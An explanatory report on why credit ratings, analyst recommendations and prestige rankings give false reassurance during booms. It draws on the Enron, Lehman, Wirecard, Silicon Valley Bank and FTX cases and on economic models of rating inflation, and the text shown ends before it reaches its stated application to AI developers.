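# Why Company Ratings and Prestige Rankings Fail in Booms, and How AI Developers Are Rated

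## What ratings and rankings measure, and what counts as failure

Company ratings and rankings are judgments that outsiders publish for readers who lack the time or access to examine the companies themselves. Credit ratings are among the oldest still widely used. John Moody devised his grades for American railroad bonds in 1908. Investors, lenders, job-seekers and regulators now also consult stock analysts' recommendations, magazine lists of admired companies, corporate governance scores, and scorecards on topics such as safety. Each kind of rater has praised companies that collapsed soon afterwards.

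This report examines why raters make this mistake, why booms seem to encourage it, and whether a rater can design a rating that enthusiasm distorts less. It starts with case histories, then covers economic models of raters' incentives, statistical studies of credit ratings and stock analysts, the record of reputation surveys and governance scores, and experiments. Together, these provide a checklist of design features for assessing the credit ratings, safety scorecards, leaderboards and outside evaluations that AI developers face in 2026.

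### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) defines it as an opinion on the borrower's ability and willingness to meet its obligations in full and on time. S&P, Moody's and Fitch issue most of the world's credit ratings. They rate both borrowers as a whole and individual bonds, which may be safer or riskier than the company that issued them.

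S&P's grades run from AAA to D, with plus and minus signs dividing most of them into finer steps, or notches. A grade of BBB- or higher (Baa3 at Moody's) is investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or junk. Many insurers and pension funds require investment grade, and some fund managers must sell a bond that loses it. Governments use the grades too. At the hearing that the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs published as *Rating the Raters* (2002), Senator Joseph Lieberman said that hundreds of American laws and regulations require ratings.

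The table shows S&P's shortened definition of each grade and the share of companies in that grade that defaulted within a year. The default figures come from S&P's annual study, *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (Serino and Kraemer, 2025).

| Grade | Meaning | Average, 1981–2024 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Investment grade** | | | | |
| AAA | Extremely strong capacity to pay | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
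| AA | Very strong capacity | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| A | Strong, somewhat exposed to a weak economy | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.22% |
| BBB (down to BBB-) | Adequate, more exposed to a weak economy | 0.14% | 0.00% | 0.55% |
| **Speculative grade (junk)** | | | | |
| BB (from BB+) | Less vulnerable in the near term, major uncertainties | 0.56% | 0.20% | 0.76% |
| B | Able to pay now, vulnerable if conditions worsen | 2.93% | 0.25% | 10.87% |
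| CCC, CC and C | Vulnerable now; at CC, default is a virtual certainty | 26.12% | 15.24% | 49.46% |
| D | In default | | | |

Most large agencies are issuer-paid, meaning the company that wants the rating pays for it and the public reads it free. A few are investor-paid and sell their ratings to subscribers. Under either arrangement, whoever pays has a reason to pressure the rater, as S&P's guide acknowledges. As precautions, S&P keeps the staff who negotiate fees away from the analysts and has a committee vote on each rating.

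Rating analysts work from published accounts, industry and economic forecasts, and meetings with management, where they may learn things that investors cannot. They do not audit this information, and S&P disclaims any duty to verify what it receives, so a rating can be based on false accounts.

Ratings have no fixed term. S&P monitors each one and may attach an outlook, which signals a possible change over the next 6 to 24 months, or place the rating on CreditWatch, which signals a possible change, usually within 90 days. In an average year, according to Serino and Kraemer, about 72% of S&P's company ratings end the year at the level where they started, 8% rise and 11% fall. The rest end in default or withdrawal.

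### Recommendations, surveys and scores

A buy, hold or sell recommendation is a stock analyst's opinion on how a share will perform from its current price. A sound business can therefore deserve a "sell" if its shares are too expensive. Analysts use accounts, earnings forecasts and valuation models, and can change a recommendation at any time. Readers seldom pay for the research directly. Brokerage firms supply it to clients who trade through them, and may also earn investment-banking fees from the companies they rate.

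That conflict explains much of FINRA's Rule 2241, *Research Analysts and Research Reports*, which binds American brokerage firms. A firm must define each of its ratings, including the time horizon, and publish the percentage of its ratings that amount to buy, hold and sell. For each category, it must also disclose what share of the companies were banking clients in the past year. The percentages matter because analysts use the three ratings unevenly. In *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies*, Butters (2026) counted 12,840 ratings on companies in the S&P 500 share index in June 2026, of which 59.4% were buys, 35.7% holds and 4.9% sells. A "hold" is therefore near the bottom of the scale in practice, even though the word sounds neutral.

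Reputation surveys are a form of prestige ranking, an ordering by standing or admiration, that relies on the opinions of executives, analysts or the public. The best known is *Fortune* magazine's annual World's Most Admired Companies. According to Fortune's *Methodology for World's Most Admired Companies (2024)*, the magazine and its partner, the consulting firm Korn Ferry, narrowed about 1,500 large companies to the 660 with the highest revenue in their industries. Executives from the candidate companies, along with directors and analysts, then rated the companies in their own industry on nine criteria, including quality of management, quality of products and investment value. The evidence is therefore the opinion of peers and rivals, which nobody has to document. Companies on the list can advertise the result, as P&G does on its *Fortune World's Most Admired Companies* page (2026), which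 carries the award logo under licence.

Governance scores grade how a company is run, based on how independent its board is, how it pays its executives, and what rights its shareholders have. Research firms compile them largely from company filings, sell them mainly to investors, and revise them as new filings arrive. Scorecards are looser and grade companies against a list of indicators. They are often made by nonprofits funded by donations, which read companies' published policies, sometimes send a questionnaire, and publish a new edition about once a year. Most safety grades of AI developers are scorecards.

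### What a hype cycle does to the evidence

A hype cycle is a period in which expectations for an industry rise faster than evidence of its results, usually followed by a fall. It makes several things a rater depends on less reliable.

A rating agency learns what its grades mean by watching which companies default, and a young industry has had little time to produce defaults. Among companies that default, Serino and Kraemer put the median time from first rating to default at four years. For companies first rated BB, most defaults come within six years. An agency that grades a new industry too generously can therefore keep overrating it through several rounds of borrowing before anything contradicts the grades.

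Share prices fill the gap. They reflect new information, often sooner than accounts do, but in a hype cycle they also reflect the expectations that a rater is supposed to check. Moody's KMV, a sister business of the rating agency, estimated a company's chance of default from its share price and its debts. Under such a method, a rising share price lowers the estimated risk even if the company's sales have not grown. Reputation surveys also reflect these expectations, because their respondents share them. Korn Ferry (2026) called AI the major force behind that year's most-admired list, on which the chipmaker Nvidia came fourth and another chipmaker, AMD, was new to the top 50.

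Recent defaults can also be a misleading test of an agency's standards, because failures are rarest just before they become common. By that test, standards would have looked best in 2007, during the credit boom of the 2000s. Only 0.25% of B-rated companies defaulted that year, the lowest share in S&P's 44-year record, and S&P upgraded 13.6% of all the companies it rated, the highest share in that record. Two years later, more than a tenth of B-rated companies defaulted within twelve months.

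### Four kinds of failure

People who complain that "the ratings were wrong" may mean quite different things, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

A rater gets the **order wrong** when it places a company above others that turn out to be safer or better. In March 2022, Signature Bank topped FactSet's list of S&P 500 companies by share of buy ratings, with 100%. Regulators closed the bank a year later. Credit agencies test their ordering with the Gini ratio, which is 100% if every company that defaulted had a lower rating than every company that survived, and zero if the ratings do no better than chance. S&P's ratings have averaged about 83% over one year and 69% over seven. The seven-year figure for financial companies is lower, at 60%.

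Ratings are at the **wrong level** when they put companies in the right order but are too generous across the whole scale. Suppose a rater gives an A to 100 companies, a B to another 100 and a C to another 100, and readers expect 1 failure among the As, 3 among the Bs and 10 among the Cs. If 5, 15 and 40 fail instead, the order is correct, but all three groups were less safe than readers expected. A test that checks only the order would not detect this.

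The same rating can also mean different levels of risk for different products. In S&P Global's own figures, 3.49% of AAA-rated structured finance (bonds backed by pools of mortgages and other loans) defaulted within five years, about ten times the 0.34% rate for AAA-rated companies.

The agencies answer that they never promised that a grade would mean a fixed level of default risk. S&P calls its ratings relative opinions, and the manager of Moody's credit policy research wrote in Competition Policy International that the group puts most emphasis on correct ordering and on stability. This answer is fair but incomplete, because people use the grades as if they were fixed levels. A pension fund that may buy nothing below BBB-, for example, is treating BBB- as a fixed amount of safety. Moody's concedes part of the point. *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability* (Cantor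 and Mann, 2006), the agency's own account of its policy, says that it aims to keep investment-grade defaults rare when it assigns ratings. A hype cycle is especially likely to make grades wrong in level, because it lifts a whole industry together and can leave the order within it intact.

A **late change** happens when the rater reaches the right grade too late for anyone to use it. The standard example, though not a typical one, is Enron, the energy company that the agencies kept at investment grade until four days before its bankruptcy in 2001. Only about 0.5% of the defaults in S&P's records came from companies that were still investment grade when they defaulted. The median defaulter was already rated B+, well inside junk, seven years before default. But its last downgrades came late. It was rated B- nine months before default and reached CCC only about a month before.

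**Readers can mistake what a rating measures.** S&P says that its ratings do not indicate whether a bond is a good investment, yet a senator at the Enron hearing thought the public still needed to be told that rating agencies do not recommend buying or selling. A high place in a reputation survey reflects esteem among peers, but a reader may take it for a forecast. A good mark on a scorecard may show only that a company has published a policy, not that anyone follows it.

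So not every disappointment counts against a rater. From here on, "false reassurance" means a good rating given to a company that then fails on the measure that was rated. An AAA bond that loses a fifth of its price because interest rates have risen, but then repays in full, is not an example of false reassurance.

### Why agencies prefer stable ratings to fast ones

Credit ratings change late partly because agencies try to rate "through the cycle", which means ignoring ups and downs that they expect to pass. *Are credit ratings procyclical?* (Amato and Furfine, 2003) quotes S&P's guidance that a company should not get a high rating because of a temporary peak in prosperity or a low one because of a temporary slump. The ratings were meant for investors who hold a bond until it matures and care little about its price in the meantime.

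Another reason, according to Cantor and Mann, is that rating changes set off actions that are expensive to undo. A downgrade into junk can force funds to sell the company's bonds. It can also activate a rating trigger, a contract clause that makes debt fall due when a rating drops below a set level. In an extreme case, the downgrade itself helps push the company into default. If the agency later reverses the downgrade, that does not undo the sales or restore the lost loans.

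They also measured how much accuracy Moody's loses under this policy. Their sample was 2,820 companies with Moody's ratings between 1999 and 2005, of which 299 defaulted. For each company, they compared Moody's grade with one computed monthly from the share-price model. On a one-year accuracy ratio, a measure of ordering much like the Gini ratio, the price-based grades scored nearly 85% and Moody's slightly more than 80%. But the price-based grades changed 18 times for every change by Moody's. Only 13.7% of them stayed the same over a year, compared with about 78% of Moody's.

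Cantor and Mann then slowed the price-based grades by changing each one only when the model's current figure was at least five notches away, roughly the distance from A+ to BBB-. With this rule, the two systems were about equally stable, and Moody's was slightly more accurate. So it seems that the analysts' judgment helped and that the loss of accuracy came from the slowness. The comparison is Moody's own, and Cantor and Mann acknowledged that a better rule for slowing the grades might have favoured the price-based system.

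Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher (2013), in *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, found that through-the-cycle ratings are steadier at first but then prone to sudden large drops, and that they predict default less well. Rating through the cycle also assumes that the rater can tell a passing boom from a lasting change, which is the main point of dispute in a hype cycle. Amato and Furfine found signs of this difficulty in S&P's ratings of American companies from 1981 to 2001. Across all the ratings, the business cycle had little visible effect. But when S&P had just issued or changed a rating, it tended to be higher in booms and lower in downturns than the company's finances would explain. Amato and Furfine suggested that some of the apparent steadiness came from old ratings that S&P had not recently revisited.

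## Case histories: what raters said before companies collapsed

Case histories are the most familiar evidence that ratings fail. They can show in detail what information a rater had on a given day, what else it could have found, and who interpreted the same information differently. Enron is among the best-documented cases because the US Senate questioned the rating agencies under oath less than four months after the company's bankruptcy.

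### Enron

Enron began as a gas pipeline company and became one of the largest traders of gas and electricity in the United States. In 1999 it opened an online marketplace, and early in 2000 it told stock analysts that it would trade spare capacity on fibre-optic networks, which made it part of the internet boom. It used mark-to-market accounting, in which a company records a contract's estimated value immediately, before the money arrives. Clikeman explains in *Enron* that this works well where anyone can observe the market price, but that many of Enron's contracts had no established market. Enron also hid losses and debt through partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow.

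*Fortune* named Enron America's most innovative company six years in a row. According to *Fortune*, Enron's peers also ranked it first for quality of management in 2000. That ranking may have been a halo effect, in which people judge a company's other qualities by its recent financial success. The praise continued after the dot-com boom ended. eWeek's *A Tale of E-Biz Survivors* reported that students at MIT's business school, with a jury from industry, academia and the press, had named Enron eBusiness of the Year. One of the organisers said that the bubble had burst and the true winners were about to emerge.

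The credit agencies were more cautious and did not raise Enron's rating during the boom. In *Statement of Ralph G. Pellecchia* (2002), Fitch's analyst testified that Fitch kept Enron at BBB+ from 1993 until the last quarter of 2001, and that more than 60% of the companies his group rated stood higher. S&P held the same grade from December 1995. Enron lobbied for an upgrade but never got one, even when enthusiasm for broadband raised its share price from the mid-$40s to $90. But BBB+ was already too high for Enron's actual condition, and the agencies were slow to lower it when the evidence came out.

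The table shows Enron's last seven weeks. Most of it comes from a staff report, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002). The last two share prices are from Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron faces Nov. 26 deadline on partnership collateral* (2001) and de Rouffignac's *Enron downgraded to junk bond status; bankruptcy a risk* (2001). Each rating is the one in force at the end of the day.

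| 2001 | Event | Share price | Moody's / S&P / Fitch | "Buy" or "strong buy", of 15 analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 October | Enron announces a $1 billion charge and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity; the *Wall Street Journal* reports on Fastow's partnerships | – | Baa1 / BBB+ / BBB+ | 15 |
| 22 October | Enron reveals an inquiry by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | $20.65 | Baa1 / BBB+ / BBB+ | – |
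| 24 October | Fastow leaves | $16.41 | Baa1 / BBB+ / BBB+ | 12 |
| 31 October | The SEC's inquiry becomes a formal investigation | $13.90 | Baa2 / BBB+ / BBB+ | 10 |
| 8 November | Enron says it will restate more than four years of accounts | $8.41 | Baa2 / BBB / BBB- | 10 |
| 9 November | A rival, Dynegy, agrees to buy Enron | – | Baa3 / BBB- / BBB- | – |
| 19 November | Enron discloses a $690 million debt that has fallen due early | $9.06 (before the news) | Baa3 / BBB- / BBB- | – |
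| 28 November | The merger collapses; all three agencies cut Enron to junk | $1.23 (when trading stopped) | B2 / B- / CC | 4 |
| 2 December | Bankruptcy | – | Junk | 1 |

Enron's shares had peaked at $90.75 in August 2000 and started 2001 at about $84, and most of their fall came before the scandal. Stock analysts became more positive as the price fell. In August 2001, 13 of the 15 analysts recommended buying, and by mid-October all of them did. On 25 October, Raymond Niles of Salomon Smith Barney estimated a 10% to 15% chance that the scandal would begin to damage Enron's trading business. Richard Gross of Lehman Brothers kept a "strong buy" on Enron until five days after the bankruptcy. He said he could not change it because Lehman was advising Dynegy on its proposed merger with Enron and he had seen confidential information. Other analysts told the Senate that Enron had misled them. Many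 of them also worked for banks that earned fees from Enron, a type of conflict that led to an industry-wide legal settlement in 2003.

### Who doubted Enron, and why

Some people did see trouble by reading public documents. In October 2000 the hedge-fund manager James Chanos began reading Enron's filings. According to Sherman's *Enron*, he found heavy share sales by insiders and murky references to deals with the company's own officers. He was also troubled by how little Enron earned on its capital. In November he sold the shares short, meaning he borrowed shares and sold them, and would profit if the price fell before he had to buy them back.

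The following February, Chanos tipped off Bethany McLean, a reporter at *Fortune*, whose survey had honoured Enron for years. Her article, *Is Enron overpriced?* (McLean, 2001), appeared in March. When she asked how the company made its money, S&P's analyst told her, "If you figure it out, let me know," and Fitch's asked whether she had a year. In May an independent research firm, Off Wall Street, valued the shares at half their $60 price. The firm pointed to shrinking trading margins and noted that a sale to a related party had lifted quarterly earnings just above forecasts.

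These sceptics had concluded that the shares were too expensive and the accounts too obscure, but none had uncovered the whole fraud. Chanos stood to gain if others agreed with him. That was a reason to check his argument, and anyone with the filings could have checked it. At least two of the stock analysts met him early in 2001 and were not persuaded.

### The agencies' defence and the Senate's reply

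At the March 2002 hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, the agencies said that Enron had deceived them. "This was not a ratings problem," Ronald Barone of S&P told one senator. "This was a fraud problem." He testified that S&P had asked for full information about partnerships kept off Enron's balance sheet. Enron responded with presentations it called a "kitchen sink" analysis, but these left out the partnerships at the centre of the scandal. Enron had also disguised almost $4 billion of loans as financial hedges. Barone said the agencies were not forensic accountants and could not subpoena documents.

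The senators replied that the agencies had unique privileges. An SEC rule, Regulation FD, stopped companies from giving important news to favoured investors first, but it exempted rating agencies. The agencies could question managers privately and see unpublished figures. Enron also badly needed good ratings from them.

According to the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, the agencies made little use of this power. S&P's analysts did not read Enron's proxy statement, a public document for shareholders that named one of the partnerships and identified Fastow as its general partner. The agencies asked how much profit came from trading, which Moody's chief credit officer called fundamental to the analysis. Enron said it did not have such detail, and the agencies accepted that answer. They could have threatened to withdraw the rating but did not raise the possibility. On 2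 November, Barone said publicly that S&P had "a great deal of confidence" that there would be no more surprises. He later admitted that Enron's managers had told S&P they did not know what else was out there.

The staff relied on interviews, hearings and public sources and did not investigate the agencies in depth, but the most damaging details came from the rating analysts themselves. John Diaz of Moody's conceded that his agency could have dug further. Deception explains why the agencies did not know how much Enron owed, but not why they kept an investment-grade rating on a company whose profits they could not account for.

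The Enron case also shows how several opinions can rest on one source. The rating agencies relied on Enron's auditor. The chairman of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs recalled that, at an earlier hearing, a stock analyst had defended his "buy" recommendation by citing the agencies' confidence, since they had inside information that he lacked. The audit, three credit ratings and 15 recommendations therefore amounted to far fewer than 19 separate checks, although an investor might have counted them that way.

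### How rating triggers made a downgrade dangerous

By November the agencies had another problem: some of Enron's debts had rating triggers and could fall due if the agencies downgraded it.

The largest involved two trusts, Osprey and Marlin, which had debts of $2.4 billion and $915 million. Oil & Gas Journal reported that Enron would have to act on those debts if its rating fell below investment grade and its shares fell below $59.78 for Osprey or $34.13 for Marlin. By late October the shares were far below both prices, so only the rating still protected Enron. Enron said it might have to repay, refinance or sell facilities worth $3.9 billion. On the day of the downgrade, de Rouffignac put the liabilities at $3.3 billion, roughly the debts of the two trusts alone. One trading partner also told her that Enron's loss of investment grade cancelled their trading agreements.

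The agencies had not known about at least one other trigger. When S&P cut Enron to BBB- on 9 November, it set off a $690 million demand that Enron disclosed ten days later. Enron told S&P that its current managers had not known of the obligation either. S&P reaffirmed the investment-grade rating the next day.

Bond researchers at the bank Credit Suisse First Boston (CSFB) were slow to see how much depended on Enron's credit rating. On 24 October, CSFB's *Enron Third Quarter Earnings and Investor Call Update* (2001) called Enron's bonds attractive and a fall to the bottom of investment grade unlikely. Four weeks later, CSFB's *Market Flash* (2001) warned that a cut to junk could "potentially cripple" the company.

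When an agency expects a company with such triggers to survive with a merger and default without one, an investment-grade rating obscures the risk of default, but a junk rating may cause the default. Fitch's written comments conveyed this risk more clearly than its letter grade did. On 21 November, Fitch called Enron's condition "untenable" without the merger, but it kept the grade at BBB- for another week.

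Moody's nearly cut Enron to junk sooner. Diaz testified that its rating committee decided on Ba2 around 7 November, but Moody's held back the announcement when it learned that the merger terms were changing. Senior bankers from Citigroup and J.P. Morgan, which were financing the deal, then telephoned or met Moody's executives. The parties added new money and made it harder for Dynegy to walk away, and Moody's settled on Baa3. Diaz said that the new terms decided the matter and that fear of the consequences would not have stopped a downgrade. Nobody can check his motives from the record, but the banks, which had their own money at stake, clearly treated the rating as something they could influence. CNN's *Credit Rating Agencies Come Under Fire Because of Enron Collapse* (2002) suggested in the agencies' defence that, because of the triggers, they may have had no way to signal trouble without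 bankrupting Enron within days. That defence is good for November 2001 but much weaker for the years before, when a lower rating would have made it harder for Enron to build up such debts.

### Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank with large holdings of mortgages and commercial property, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. S&P still rated it A and Moody's A2, both five notches above junk, whereas Enron's ratings had fallen to junk before it filed.

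The agencies had lowered their assessments of Lehman in small steps. S&P changed its outlook to negative on 21 March, days after the near-collapse of another investment bank, Bear Stearns, and cut the rating from A+ to A on 2 June. Fitch Ratings' *Fitch Downgrades Short- and Long-Term Ratings of Lehman Brothers; Outlook Remains Negative* (2008) followed on 9 June, and Moody's cut its rating from A1 to A2 on 17 July. Lehman's case against a Fitch downgrade, set out in draft slides, included the claim that Moody's and a smaller agency, DBRS, were going to leave their ratings unchanged.

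On 10 September Lehman announced a $3.9 billion quarterly loss. Moody's (2008) placed the A2 rating under review with "direction uncertain", because a sale to a stronger bank might raise the rating. Without a deal, Moody's expected to cut Lehman to the Baa range, which is still investment grade. It described the bank's liquidity (its ready access to cash) as firm. A Lehman executive forwarded the statement to a colleague, commenting that it put the bank in "a very tight box". Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

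S&P defended its Lehman rating differently from its Enron rating. As CFO reported, the agency argued that Lehman had a strong business and enough cash for any reasonably foreseeable stress, and that it was destroyed by a panic that credit analysis could not have anticipated. Yet S&P also acknowledged that companies that rely heavily on short-term borrowing are especially vulnerable to panic. Lehman was such a company, and Bear Stearns had shown the danger in March. It seems that a credit rating should count a lasting dependence on other people's confidence as a weakness.

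Others saw more than the agencies did, though perhaps less than people later claimed. The hedge-fund manager David Einhorn, who had shorted Lehman, attacked its accounts in a speech on 21 May 2008, *Accounting Ingenuity* (Einhorn, 2008). He asked why the bank had written down $6.5 billion of complex debt securities by only $200 million. Weeks later Lehman reported a large loss, and on 1 July Michigan Public's *A Hedge Fund Manager's Crusade To Expose Losses* (2008) concluded that he had been right about the hidden losses.

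In IESE's *Lehman Brothers collapse* (2012), the finance professor Pablo Fernández takes the opposite view. He counted 106 analysts' reports on Lehman between January and September 2008. Only one recommended selling, because the shares were about $5 too expensive. The price of insurance against a Lehman default had peaked in March and then settled near the level for other large banks. Fernández argues that people who called the bankruptcy inevitable were speaking with hindsight. His argument is reasonable for the bankruptcy itself, which also depended on whether the government would arrange a rescue, as it had for Bear Stearns. Einhorn's claim that Lehman's assets were worth less than it reported, and that it needed more capital, was narrower and easier to check.

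### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments, was a rare European technology success. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 largest listed companies, and its market value passed €20 billion. Moody's first rated it in August 2019, at Baa3, the lowest investment grade.

By then, doubts about Wirecard were public. Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times* had questioned its accounts since 2015, and short sellers had published accusations in 2016. In early 2019 the newspaper reported, based on internal documents and whistleblowers, that Wirecard staff in Singapore had faked contracts. Its reporters also visited the addresses of supposed business partners in the Philippines and found little sign of the businesses. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, responded by banning new short sales of Wirecard shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint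 against journalists and short sellers. Many bank analysts kept recommending the shares.

In April 2020 KPMG said after a special audit that it could not verify most of the profits in question. On 18 June Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, refused to approve the accounts because €1.9 billion of cash was missing. The next day Moody's cut the rating six notches to B3, and it soon withdrew the rating. Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June.

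As with Enron, the rating depended on false accounts that an auditor had approved. This time, though, Moody's issued its first rating months after a major newspaper had reported specific, checkable allegations, so it had no earlier opinion of its own to overcome. The doubters had obtained documents from insiders and gone to see whether the partners existed, which was simple but outside a rating agency's normal routine.

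### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, collapsed for reasons other than fraud. During the technology boom of 2020 and 2021, its customers deposited far more money than it could lend to them, and it put much of that money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

The bank's own accounts showed that at the end of 2022 it had about $15 billion of losses on bonds it intended to hold to maturity, compared with total equity of about $16 billion. Accounting rules let it leave these losses out of its capital. The accounts also showed that more than 90% of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so most depositors had good reason to leave quickly if they became worried.

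William Martin, a short seller, described Silicon Valley Bank's problem on Twitter in January 2023, and in February the newsletter writer Byrne Hobart calculated that the bank would be close to insolvent if it valued its bonds at market prices. Moody's still rated the parent company A3, and in the week of its collapse the bank was advertising its fifth consecutive year on *Forbes* magazine's list of America's Best Banks. Moody's cut its rating by one notch, to Baa1, on 8 March, after the bank had sold bonds at a loss and announced that it needed new capital. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

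An agency cannot claim it was deceived in this case. It could argue, as S&P did for Lehman, that a bank can survive paper losses as long as its depositors stay. The bank's failure shows how much its survival depended on them staying.

### FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Bahamas, was not publicly traded and had no credit rating from the large agencies, but it had prestige. Venture capital firms valued it at $32 billion in January 2022, and in August *Fortune* put its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, on its cover and asked whether he was the next Warren Buffett. After FTX collapsed, press reports noted that Truvalue Labs, a firm that derives governance scores largely from news and other public text, had scored FTX above ExxonMobil on leadership and governance.

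Outsiders had much less to examine than in the other cases. They did know of an obvious conflict of interest, since Bankman-Fried also owned Alameda Research, a trading firm that did business on FTX. The short seller Marc Cohodes raised doubts about FTX during 2022, mainly because he could not see how it made so much money. On 2 November, the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, much of which consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX could not pay them because it had lent their deposits to Alameda. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

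FTX's new chief executive, John Ray, who had also managed Enron's liquidation, reported that many companies in the FTX group had never held a board meeting. A rater could have learned this by asking for the minutes, and should have declined to give a score if FTX refused to provide them.

### The problem with studying only failures

These five companies attract attention because they failed, which limits what anyone can infer from them. All 15 of Enron's analysts recommended buying in October 2001, but across all companies that year, about two-thirds of recommendations were buys and fewer than 2% were sells. When raters praise most companies, most companies that collapse will have been praised, whether or not the praise had anything to do with the collapse. Someone has probably also criticised almost every large company, so a search after a bankruptcy will usually find a critic who seems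 to have predicted it.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 1% of companies collapse, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of those that do. It also appears in 10% of sound companies. For 1,000 companies the results are:

| | Collapse | Survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No warning | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 companies that showed the warning sign collapsed. A company with the sign therefore had about a 7% chance of collapse, compared with 1% overall, which might justify a closer look but hardly a junk rating. Someone who studies only the ten collapses will find the sign in eight of them and may think that raters were blind to ignore it. Reducing false alarms would do the most to make the sign more reliable. If it appeared in only 1% of sound companies, about 45% of the companies showing it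 would collapse.

Warnings that turn out to be wrong are easy to forget. In June 2000 Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, warned that Amazon could run out of cash within a year. The company was losing money and had borrowed heavily, so his reasoning resembled that of the people who were right about Enron. Amazon survived and became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Einhorn, who was right about Lehman, later lost money betting against Amazon, Netflix and Tesla as their shares rose.

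Raters have also been right to resist investors' enthusiasm. Global Crossing built fibre-optic networks during the telecommunications boom, and at its peak investors valued it at more than $40 billion. According to CNN, none of the three large agencies ever gave it an investment-grade rating. It went bankrupt in January 2002, eight weeks after Enron. The retailer Kmart, which S&P had rated junk for six years, failed the same month. Neither case became a famous example of good rating, presumably because correct warnings don't lead to public hearings.

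Being wrong also has different consequences for short sellers and rating agencies. Chanos could choose a few targets and needed only some of them to fall to make a profit. An agency must grade thousands of companies, and a false alarm can raise a sound company's borrowing costs or set off its rating triggers. It would be unreasonable to expect an agency to act on every suspicion that would lead a short seller to bet against a company.

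The cases show better than any average whether a particular check was possible. S&P could have read Enron's proxy statement, and Moody's could have asked to see evidence of Wirecard's partners. Staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs suggested why agencies might skip such work. They accepted that credit ratings are generally right, but pointed out that most companies are honest. An agency that accepts every company's accounts without checking them will therefore be right most of the time, which gives it little reason to pay for the checks that would catch the dishonest ones.

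## Economic models of why ratings get worse in a boom

Rating agencies reply that they do have a reason to spend money on careful work, because nobody would want their ratings if investors stopped trusting them. In 2006 an S&P executive told a Senate committee that the hallmark of the agency's success was "our reputation for independence and objectivity". Hunt (2009), in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*, calls this the reputational-capital view. On this view, a good reputation takes years to build and then earns the agency money, so selling generous ratings for a quick fee would put that income at risk. Several legal scholars accepted the argument, and some concluded that rating agencies needed no further regulation.

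Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* presents a model in which reputation keeps issuer-paid ratings sound. In that model, the remaining distortion comes from issuers who obtain a rating and then keep it private.

But reputation protects readers only if they notice a bad rating, blame the rater for it and take their business elsewhere, and if the lost business is worth more to the rater than today's fee. The 2008 crisis set off what Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, call an explosion of research on rating agencies. Much of it examines what happens when one of these conditions fails.

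### New products

Hunt's own objection is that a rater has no reputation to lose when it first rates a new kind of product. Suppose a competent rating of a new product is worth $1,000 to an investor, and an incompetent one costs her $500 by leading her to a worse investment than she would have chosen alone. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that the rater understands the product, the rating's expected value is $750 minus $125, or $625, and she is right to buy it at any lower price.

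The rater, however, knows whether it understands the product. If it does not, it still does better by selling the rating now and earning less once the results are known than by declining and earning nothing. In this example the investor pays for the rating, so issuers' fees do not cause the problem. Hunt argues that more competition or disclosure would not solve it.

The argument depends on bad ratings of new products not hurting the rater's older business. Moody's had rated Johnson & Johnson's bonds for nearly a century, and Hunt doubts that misjudging mortgage products would make investors trust those ratings much less. Moody's revenue from rating investment-grade company bonds rose during the credit crisis. Hunt also assumes that the rater knows its own limits. In a hype cycle, it may sincerely believe that it understands the new industry, which leaves its readers no better off.

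### Why an established reputation deters less in a boom

A rater with a long record in its market has more to lose, but a boom makes the loss less likely. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, a paper that reached print in 2012, show that an agency gains by inflating a rating when its fee exceeds the reputation it can expect to lose. In simplified form, it inflates when:

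fee > chance of default × chance of being caught × value of reputation

The table applies this rule to made-up numbers. "Caught" means that, after a default, investors realise the rater knew better.

| | Boom | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for a good rating | 3 | 1 |
| Chance that the product defaults | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of being caught if it does | 90% | 90% |
| Value of the rater's reputation | 50 | 50 |
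| Expected loss from inflating | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| More profitable choice | Inflate | Rate honestly |

The default rate matters more than the fee in this example. If the boom fee of 3 came with the slump's default rate, the rater would stay honest, since 3 is less than 4.5. At the boom's actual default rate, the rater would stay honest only if its reputation were worth more than about 167.

*Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro 2010, published in a journal in 2013) reaches a similar result without assuming that the agency lies. In its model, the agency decides only how much to spend on analysts. Good investments never default, and bad ones default with probability *p*. Every analyst recognises a good investment, but better-paid analysts mistake fewer bad ones for good. The agency earns a fee only when it gives a good rating. Investors cannot see what it spends, and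 they trust it until an investment it rated good defaults, after which they never trust it again.

Catching one more bad investment therefore gains the agency:

*p* × (value of its future business) − fee

An agency that refuses to give a bad investment a good rating loses the fee for certain, but it protects its reputation only if the investment would have defaulted. A boom lowers the probability of default, *p*, and raises the fee, so the agency gains less by refusing. There are also fewer bad investments to catch in a boom, which lowers the return on employing a skilled analyst.

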